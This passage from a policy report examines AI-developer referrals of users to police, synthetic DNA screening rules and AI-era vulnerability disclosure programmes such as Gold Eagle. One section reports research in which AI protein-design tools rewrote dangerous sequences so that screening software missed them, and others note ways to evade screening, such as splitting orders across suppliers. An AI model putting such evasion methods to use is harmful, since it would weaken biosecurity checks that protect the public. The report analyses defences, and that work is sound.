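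Most of the reports lead to no visible action. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, and at the median bank the authorities followed up on about 4%. Banks want fewer obligations, so the institute had a reason to publicise a low figure. In 2020, GAO estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the same law in their work between 2015 and 2018.

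The two findings are compatible, because a report may sit unread for years and then prove valuable when its subject's name comes up in another case. A database of AI referrals could work the same way, for example by connecting the brother's chatbot conversations with his DNA order. But it would store suspicions based on what people had said, and the reasonable-suspicion rule described earlier could keep many of them out of a shared police database.

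The penalties are the part of bank reporting law least worth copying. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report and almost never suffers for reporting too much, so it has good reason to report doubtful cases. An AI developer facing the same penalties would send the police many of the 1.2 million flags instead of paying people to sort them. Banks can also identify suspicious cases more easily than developers can, because money laundering leaves records of amounts, dates and account numbers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect customers' ordinary bank records, but it is unlikely to rule the same way on intimate conversations.

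### Why reports of child abuse material work differently

American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that receives federal money. NCMEC adds what it can about the suspect's location and passes the report to the right police force, often abroad. It received 20.5 million reports in 2024. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page, about 300 times the rate at which it later referred users to the police over possible violence.

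The system can handle this volume partly because the reports concern specific images, which are usually illegal whatever the sender intended. Software can compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of images people have already checked, and a second reviewer can look at the same image and reach the same conclusion.

New images are harder to detect. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool to find them (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). According to OpenAI figures reported in Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the tool cut the number of images needing review by 48% in early tests while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Even this tool only ranks images for human reviewers, who still have a picture to judge.

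Reviewers have no equivalent catalogue of known plots to help them identify dangerous intent. Asking how a virus spreads is lawful, and a nurse, a novelist or someone planning murder might use identical words. A reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do, and two careful reviewers may disagree, as OpenAI's staff apparently did over Van Rootselaar.

Mistakes happen even when a report is based on a specific item, such as a photo. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture. The police investigated the father and found that he had done nothing wrong, but Google still refused to restore his account.

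The volume also strains the police. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2024 that officers struggled to tell urgent CyberTipline reports from minor ones, often because platforms left out important details. Estimates suggest that about 5% to 8% of American reports led to an arrest. The police would have more trouble ranking millions of reports about worrying questions, which are less clearly criminal than the material reported to the CyberTipline.

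Some parts of the system would transfer well. A single office could receive AI referrals in a standard form, send them to the right police force and require companies to preserve the conversations. Congress could protect companies that report in good faith. It could also copy the rule that platforms must report what they know about but need not search for it, which helps keep courts from treating their scanning as government action. But a company could then avoid the duty to report by not looking. A law might therefore apply only to developers of frontier models and require them to publish how they monitor for misuse. The constitutional risk would grow as the law came closer to dictating that monitoring.

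### Privacy objections

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users, Al-Sibai found many people furious, including one who compared the practice to Stalin's rule. Reporting may also discourage someone with violent thoughts from talking about them, so that he misses a response that might have calmed him down or led him to see a doctor. Therapists have worked under a duty to warn for decades without losing their patients, but they can explain the limits of confidentiality face to face. A chatbot company could at least state its threshold for reporting where users will see it.

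Civil liberties groups also expect such a system to expand beyond its original purpose. A filter built for pathogens could later screen for drug use, illegal abortions or plans for a protest, and a government could press the company to report those as well. A company's promise not to do this is weak protection, because the company can quickly change its policy. A statute would be stronger if it limited any reporting duty to threats to life and barred the authorities from using referrals for lesser offences.

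A police visit may do harm, particularly to someone in a mental health crisis. Supporters of referrals reply that the police can respond without a raid, for example by quietly checking their own records or bringing a nurse on a visit. That is true where such services exist, but the developer cannot control how the police respond to its report. The developer should therefore state in the report how confident it is and what it does not know.

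A user who is reported to the authorities usually has no chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but they can't challenge a referral they never learn of. Companies shouldn't give advance notice, though, because it would warn real plotters. According to Rijo, the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, a court may have to judge the man's messages without knowing whether the chatbot encouraged him, misunderstood him or was playing a part in a story. A company that refers a user should preserve both sides of the conversation, and the defence should be able to see them.

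## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

If a plotter uses an open-weight model, its developer has no conversation to report to the authorities, but the plotter still needs biological material and will probably have to buy some of it. Synthesis screening checks that purchase, so it works the same way whichever AI model the buyer used.

### Why DNA is a useful checkpoint

Synthetic DNA is genetic material that a supplier makes to match a sequence the customer sends as a text file. Laboratories order it online for vaccines, diagnostic tests and everyday research. It has become very cheap. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that scientists spent $300,000 making the poliovirus genome in 2002 and that the material would now cost less than $1,000.

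The essay reports on joint research that compared DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order shows who the customer is and what they want to make, while a pipette purchase doesn't reveal the buyer's plans. Long pieces of DNA are also hard to produce at home, and only about 200 companies sell them, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

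The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They accept that access to live pathogens is a comparably important checkpoint, because someone who obtains a live pathogen does not have to build one. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a related objection in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science. She points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

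No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and there is no record of screening having stopped an attack. The argument for screening therefore rests on what an attacker would need.

### What happens to an order

The supplier's software first compares short stretches of the order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 federal rules, these stretches were 200 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) long, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). A match is only a reason to look more closely, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.

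The supplier also checks the customer. Staff may look up the buyer's institution and publications and search sanctions lists. Checking the customer usually costs more than checking the sequence, for which free software exists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a human check could cost a fifth of the price of a small first order.

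If the software flags a sequence, a specialist may review it. Companies and the government have disagreed about how much to leave to the software. The method in the 2010 federal guidance used only the closest match in the database, while members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had a person read the whole list of matches (The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The government's method was easier to apply consistently, but a person reading the whole list may notice a danger that isn't apparent from the closest match.

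The supplier then fills the order, asks for more information, or refuses and reports the concern to the FBI. It should also keep a record of the orders it fills. If investigators later find a dangerous agent, they can use the records to work out who bought the parts.

### American rules from 2010 to October 2026

In 2006, journalists at the Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted them properly. Some companies began screening orders over the next few years, and the Department of Health and Human Services published *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The guidance was voluntary and covered only sequences of 200 base pairs or more that were unique to pathogens and toxins on government lists.

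The department's 2023 update was also voluntary but much broader. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), the update extended the guidance to RNA, stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, and benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The department also asked suppliers to look for any sequence that helps an organism cause disease, as soon as that became practical.

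In April 2024, the White House science office issued a screening framework that President Biden's order on AI had requested. It required scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. A supplier could qualify by posting a statement that it screened on its website, or by sending one to the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024)). Nobody had to check the statement, and IFP reports that later tests found that some suppliers that claimed to screen did it badly.

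*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the government's plan to introduce the framework in two stages. The basic checks would start on 26 April 2025. From 13 October 2026, suppliers would also have to screen 50-nucleotide stretches, check whether short pieces could be combined into a dangerous sequence, and flag sequences known to cause harm even if they were not from a listed organism.

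On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking the science office whether it was considering tighter rules and what powers it needed from Congress. Meanwhile, suppliers were deciding whether to invest in a system the government had said it would change.

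The October change was the hardest part for suppliers. Software can easily check whether a sequence resembles one on a list, but working out what an unfamiliar sequence does is a research problem. Ram (2026) wrote in Law360 on 2 October that the government had promised guidance on this shift from resemblance to function but had not issued it. It is unclear how many suppliers made the change on 13 October. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days later.

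### The November 2026 policy

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires federally funded life scientists to use certified suppliers. This rule also applies to organisations that receive the money through another grantee. As NTI explains, certified suppliers must check who their customers are, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also decide which sequences count as dangerous and test suppliers itself, so a company can no longer qualify just by stating that it complies.

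Agencies enforce the policy through their grants. A grantee that violates it can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can lead to penalties for the whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

Suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve to the authorities, and verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal bodies such as the FBI. The screeners' reports could help in a case like the invented plot, because the FBI would receive the flag even if the customer's answer satisfied the supplier, and could compare it with the sister's call. But the FBI will also have to read many flags that have innocent explanations.

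However, the policy does not cover private buyers like the man in that plot. Suppliers may screen them but are not required to. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT told Science that he hopes companies will screen every buyer. He also criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum, because a plotter might assemble shorter pieces.

Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Gronvall notes that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

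NIST may lack the money for its new duties, which the policy makes subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that enough money will arrive in time. A future president can also revise the policy without congressional approval.

### Bills to cover private buyers

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, regardless of who is paying. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in federal oversight.

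The bill and a similar one in the House, H.R. 10197, were still pending on 12 November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless enacted first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules to follow within a year. Even on that schedule, private buyers might not face mandatory checks until 2028.

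The bill has progressed slowly despite having prominent supporters. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by FAI, one of the letter's organisers, lists national security experts and DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. The letter calls screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

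The AI companies had little to lose by giving their support, since the new duties would fall on another industry. The DNA companies have more at stake, because a law would stop rivals from undercutting those that already screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily, which may protect them from smaller competitors. Free screening tools and public NIST standards would reduce that danger.

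Legislators in California and New York have proposed their own screening laws. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, supports national rules but argues that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### British and European rules

The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 on screening both sequences and customers. The guidance is voluntary and lacks even the funding condition that the United States had at the time. An IFP essay reports that the UK government named mandatory screening a priority in 2025. It also cites British research estimating that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed probability of a man-made pandemic, which nobody knows.

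The European Commission proposed a stronger system in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

| Rules | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Suppliers to federally funded customers | Loss of grants; False Claims Act | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Commerce Department rules | Pending in Congress |
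| UK guidance | Nobody; voluntary | None | In use since October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states; fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed |

The European proposal would cover private buyers, unlike the American policy. But 27 governments would enforce it, so a supplier might face a stricter audit in one country than in another.

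American rules already influence some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so suppliers abroad have a reason to meet those rules. According to IFP, at least one German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to be eligible for US grants.

### Why most of the market is not enough

A plotter can choose where to buy, and after a refusal he can try another supplier. So even if 80% of suppliers screen their orders, his chance of failure may be below 80%.

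A simple model with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a supplier that screens stops 90% of dangerous orders, and half of those lead the police to the buyer. A buyer who is stopped but not found tries again until he succeeds.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer's chance of success if he picks suppliers at random | If he knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
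| 40% | 78% | 100% |
| 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from zero to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 100% lowers that chance by 26. This result depends on reporting. If stopped orders never led the police to him, he would eventually succeed by placing more orders, even if every supplier screened, because each supplier misses a tenth of dangerous orders.

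IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, on a more detailed model and found a similar pattern. Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% added almost no protection, but protection improved quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP recommends a target of 80% and argues, against critics, that one careless supplier does not ruin the whole system as long as buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen.

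The paper compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is limited because a car thief steals repeatedly and risks taking a car with a tracker each time, whereas a plotter may need only one successful purchase and may not care about prison. The 2% figure also fits badly with the paper's finding that low coverage achieves almost nothing.

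The American policy may make it harder to keep buyers from knowing which suppliers screen orders. Funded scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, so someone planning an attack could probably find out too and look for an uncertified one. A law covering every supplier would solve this problem within the United States.

Nobody knows how much of the world market already screens orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. That total is much larger than IFP's 200, probably because it includes companies that make only short pieces. Some suppliers may screen without advertising it, but IFP reports that in 2025 a supplier sent a short fragment of Ebola DNA to its authors' shared office without asking any questions.

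Split orders are harder to catch than single ones because a buyer can divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that each sees a piece too short to identify. SecureDNA, a free screening tool, can check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, but it cannot show one supplier what another has sold. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new methods of joining short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

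Suppliers could detect an order split among them by comparing records, and work has begun on a clearinghouse for this. They have good reasons to hesitate, because an order can reveal a drug company's unpublished research and sharing customers' names could harm innocent people. A clearinghouse that covered only American suppliers would miss a piece bought in Shenzhen, but sharing across borders will be harder still. Mehta and Hopkins report that mistrust between the United States and China discourages companies from sharing information about suspicious customers.

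### When AI disguises a sequence

In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in Science that AI tools for designing proteins could alter dangerous sequences enough that screening software, which looked for resemblance to the originals, often missed them. The researchers worked on computers and made none of the dangerous proteins.

The researchers told the US government and the makers of screening software about their findings before publishing, which gave the makers time to update their products. The updated software caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences that were most likely to work. This process resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computing. The researchers also withheld the most sensitive data from the paper, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, vets people who ask to see it.

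A sequence that escapes the screening software may still be useless to an attacker. IFP reports that researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had rewritten in a similar way, and the proteins did not reliably keep their function. IFP concluded in June 2026 that disguised sequences were not the most urgent problem, because an attacker could more easily find a supplier that did not screen.

Five months later, Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio were more worried. They wrote that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated further. The original study used design tools from around 2023, so the repair is weak evidence of how well the software handles newer ones. Developers are working on programs that predict what a sequence does, but these predictions are less reliable than matching a sequence to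 a known pathogen.

The repair was also voluntary, and it helps only the suppliers that install it. NIST's verification will cover only suppliers that want federally funded customers. NTI wants Congress to let NIST regularly test screening software against AI-designed sequences, so that finding the next weakness does not depend on a company choosing to look for it.

### Would customer checks work for AI?

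AI developers could use the same kind of customer checks as DNA suppliers, often called know-your-customer. Checking everyone would make little sense. At $1.18 each, checking a chatbot's 1.2 billion users would cost about $1.4 billion, and most of them never ask about pathogens. Checking a million biologists who want advanced help that the model normally refuses would cost about $1.2 million.

AI developers could adapt the customer check more easily than the sequence check. A developer would need to collect each user's name, employer and field of work, which another company could verify without reading any conversations. But a DNA supplier also has a sequence that a second expert can examine, whereas a developer has only the user's questions.

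IFP proposes a central system in which a scientist proves her identity and purpose once and uses the same credential with DNA suppliers and AI developers. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on one. The system could flag a person who applies to an AI company after a DNA supplier has refused them. Scientists would probably trust it more if the police did not run it, but spies and criminals would still want to steal its list of people with access to dangerous knowledge.

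The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give account details, but not messages, to private organisations, so a developer could probably tell a private credentialing body that it had closed a customer's account. Explaining why would be harder, because the reason might reveal what the customer had written. Other privacy laws may also apply, so companies would want a safe harbour before they joined.

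When an applicant fails a check, the developer can immediately keep the model's safeguards on, without waiting for the police as it does after a referral. Someone should still investigate applicants who use a false identity or keep applying under different names. Under the new DNA policy, comparable warnings go to the FBI, and an AI scheme would need a recipient with the same access to suppliers' reports.

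AI developers' customer checks cannot stop a plotter who uses an open-weight model, and they are weak against a scientist with good credentials. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters worked at an Army laboratory, and someone in that position could have passed a check of his employer and publications. DNA suppliers address this risk by screening the sequence even when they know the customer. AI developers should likewise keep monitoring users after approving them.

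## Sharing and fixing software vulnerabilities

When a company fixes a software vulnerability, or security flaw, it blocks every attacker who relied on it, whether they use a commercial AI model, an open-weight one or none, whereas a DNA supplier that refuses an order stops only one buyer. Security researchers had a working system for reporting vulnerabilities long before AI models could find them, but the models now find so many that the people who check and repair them are falling behind.

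### From discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher's AI model finds a flaw in a free program that several manufacturers use in their water pump controllers. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she first tells the program's maintainers privately. If she can't reach them, or if the flaw affects too many manufacturers for her to contact, she can ask a coordinator for help. The main U.S. coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

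She would file her report through VINCE, a web platform that the institute runs. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page also directs people there. She could report anonymously, or leave her contact details and join the discussion with the manufacturers, as Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains.

| Step | What happens | Common cause of delay |
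|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder describes the flaw and how to reproduce it | The maker has no contact address |
| Validation | Someone checks that the flaw is real and how serious it is | There are too few analysts |
| Removal of duplicates | Staff combine reports of the same flaw | Finders describe one flaw in different ways |
| Notice | The coordinator tells every affected maker | Nobody knows which products contain the code |
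| Patch | The makers write and test a repair | Volunteers have little time; some products have no support |
| Publication | The makers announce the flaw and the patch | Makers finish at different times |
| Installation | Users update their systems | Operators can't easily stop a pump or a hospital scanner |

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first contacts the software's maker, even if there is no patch. This deadline stops a maker from ignoring a report, but publication also helps attackers, who can compare a program's old and new versions to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, writes that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) within minutes. The security firm Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches came on average seven days after exploits.

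A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that lacked the patch and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but the exploit was already on the internet, so a small group could have obtained it too.

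Installing fixes can go faster when the danger is obvious. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a news digest from an Australian research institute, relays a BBC report about a major flaw that researchers found in commercial fridges and freezers in late October. Within about a month, the researchers, companies' IT teams and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had secured tens of thousands of these units in supermarkets, restaurants, warehouses and stadiums. Cyberattacks elsewhere in Europe had already spoiled food at hundreds of stores.

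### Why more discoveries can mean fewer repairs

AI produces reports of software flaws far faster than people can check and fix them, according to Luta Security, a firm that advises on vulnerability disclosure. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that the volume of these reports has also drastically reduced the quality of data in the CVE database, which gives each publicly known flaw a shared reference number.

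This can slow repairs. Suppose a team has 80 hours a week for security work. Checking a report takes one hour, repairing a real flaw takes four, and half the reports are wrong or duplicates.

| Reports a week | Real flaws among them | Repairs if the team checks every report | Repairs if a clearinghouse checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

A team that receives 80 reports a week and checks them all has no time left for repairs. If a clearinghouse did the checking, the team would have time for repairs, but 20 real flaws would still go unrepaired each week, or 520 in half a year. From then on, the clearinghouse could help mainly by telling the team which flaws to repair first.

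A sensible team wouldn't check every report in full, so the figure of zero is too pessimistic. Checking may also be getting easier. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at using AI models to separate real flaws from bogus reports. If he is right, patching is now the bottleneck. AI can write patches too, but someone still has to make sure that a patch doesn't stop equipment such as pumps from working.

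### Project Glasswing

One answer to the surge is to give defenders a powerful model before attackers get a similar one. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

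Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Outsiders could check this one because OpenBSD's developers had fixed it. They could check few of the others, because more than 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. For some of these, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it had found the flaws by the time the fingerprints were published.

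The best early evidence that software makers can keep up with the flaws AI finds comes from Mozilla. In April it released a Firefox update that fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla has paid security staff and controls its own updates, which most copies of Firefox install automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings has neither advantage, and neither does a water company whose pumps depend on that program.

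Glasswing lets a private company decide who gets the head start. A small utility outside the programme benefits only if a participant fixes software the utility uses and the utility then installs the patch. The head start is also temporary, since other developers will release models with similar capabilities.

Several industry schemes have followed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Linux Foundation created Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and that Chainguard started Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. Both focus on open-source software and include participants in Glasswing and in OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The schemes bring more people to work on vulnerabilities, but a researcher who finds one may no longer know whom to tell first. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

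### What Gold Eagle does

The US government added to these many efforts with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He was to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and to work "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order covers government access to AI models before release.

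Under the order, the clearinghouse should keep different teams from scanning the same software, find and validate flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports.

The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with support from CISA and the Defense Department, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which may explain the unusual choice of a finance ministry to handle software flaws. A senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would rank the flaws and repair them while limiting the risk to the firms installing the patches. In July, they were still building a way to tell those firms about flaws without the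 information leaking.

On 14 August CISA and the Treasury released software that is also called Gold Eagle. It takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, validates them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov. A report that meets the requirements of CISA's disclosure programme then becomes a case in VINCE, where CERT/CC can contact the maker of the affected software. Gold Eagle's software covers the first three steps in the table above, and the later steps depend on people the clearinghouse does not employ.

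Companies do not have to report flaws to Gold Eagle, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but does not order them. CISA can tell civilian federal agencies to install a patch by a certain date, but it has no such general power over a private water company. The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 2026 has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting them.

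### Doubts about Gold Eagle

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists about it. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it because the private sector was "doing a great job". He argued that the government should restaff CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, was more hopeful about a clearinghouse that checked reports and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that it could stop duplicate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

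These critics are not neutral, because they work in the industry that Gold Eagle might compete with or hire, but their practical objections are hard to dismiss. Moussouris said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and that without more of them reports could wait weeks or months. She also said that researchers and software makers had come to trust CERT/CC and CISA over decades, while the Treasury had no such relationships.

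A store of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target because one break-in could give thieves many exploitable flaws. In November 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, said an intruder had reached part of its systems (CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). The breach is weak evidence about VINCE's security, since Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE, but it won't help the Treasury win companies' trust.

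Officials have answered some of this, though they have said less about paying for more analysts. CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse, and that Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces the work of companies and volunteers (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of flaws at a security conference in August, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. That fits the invented example, in which ranking flaws becomes the most useful job once there are too many to repair.

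By early December the government had apparently published no figures on how many reports Gold Eagle had handled, how many flaws software makers had fixed as a result, or how long the fixes took. Moussouris had advised the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Sean Cairncross, a prominent backer of Gold Eagle, was dismissed as National Cyber Director in November.

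### How sector ISACs work

Even a well-run clearinghouse for software flaws would leave out much of what a bank or power company needs to know, such as which internet addresses an attacker is using that day. Companies share this information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). President Clinton encouraged each sector to set one up in 1998, and the banks formed theirs in 1999.

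When a bank sends a sample of malicious code to its information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), analysts compare it with other reports, remove the bank's name if asked, and send a warning to other members. They label the warning to show how widely members may share it, from red (only the individual recipients) to clear (anyone).

Most ISACs depend on members' fees, so large firms with their own analysts tend to contribute most and smaller firms may not join at all. The ISAC for state and local governments lost its CISA funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership, so a small town's water department has to pay for warnings it may lack the staff to use.

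The electricity ISAC belongs to the organisation that enforces security standards for the power grid, so it keeps its analysts apart from the enforcement staff. Without that separation, companies might expect that sharing a warning would lead to an inspection.

Evaluators have found it easier to count the threat information that organisations share than to show which attacks this sharing prevents. In 2023 GAO found that the national cybersecurity strategy did not say how the government would measure the results of information sharing. Counts can also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that Homeland Security gave private organisations 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. But the department's inspector general found in 2024 that sharing through CISA's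 automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The number of participants fell from 304 to 135.

The evidence suggests that information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) give firms a trusted way to pass on technical warnings quickly, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevents.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

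Much of this exchange relies on the 2015 information-sharing act, which lets companies monitor their own networks for threats. The act also lets them share threat indicators (technical signs of an attack, including descriptions of flaws) and defensive measures (ways to block an attack) with one another and with the government. CNA notes that the act protects monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

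Under the safe harbour, a company that follows the act's rules can't be sued for sharing, and rivals that exchange warnings do not break antitrust law. The government must keep commercial information confidential, and a company does not lose the legal privilege that covers its lawyers' advice (Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026)). In return, companies must first remove personal details they know are not directly connected to the threat.

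The act protects a company from liability for sharing information about a flaw, but not from liability for the flaw itself. If patients sue a hospital for ignoring a patch for a year, the hospital cannot avoid liability by showing that it told an ISAC about the problem.

Congress passed the act for ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown, and the deal that ended the shutdown in November revived it until 30 January 2026. After another lapse of a few days, Congress renewed it on 3 February, retroactively to the original expiry date. That extension ran to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

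The first lapse is the nearest thing to a test of how much the act matters, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the lapse appeared to have a limited effect on sharing. Supporters can reply that six weeks was too short for companies to rewrite their procedures, and that many expected Congress to renew the law. A permanent end could do more damage, particularly to new schemes whose members do not yet trust one another. Officials said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act.

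Most members of Congress who work on the subject want a long renewal of the law on sharing cyber information. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants free speech protections in the bill (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). His concern has little to do with samples of malicious code, but he can still delay the bill.

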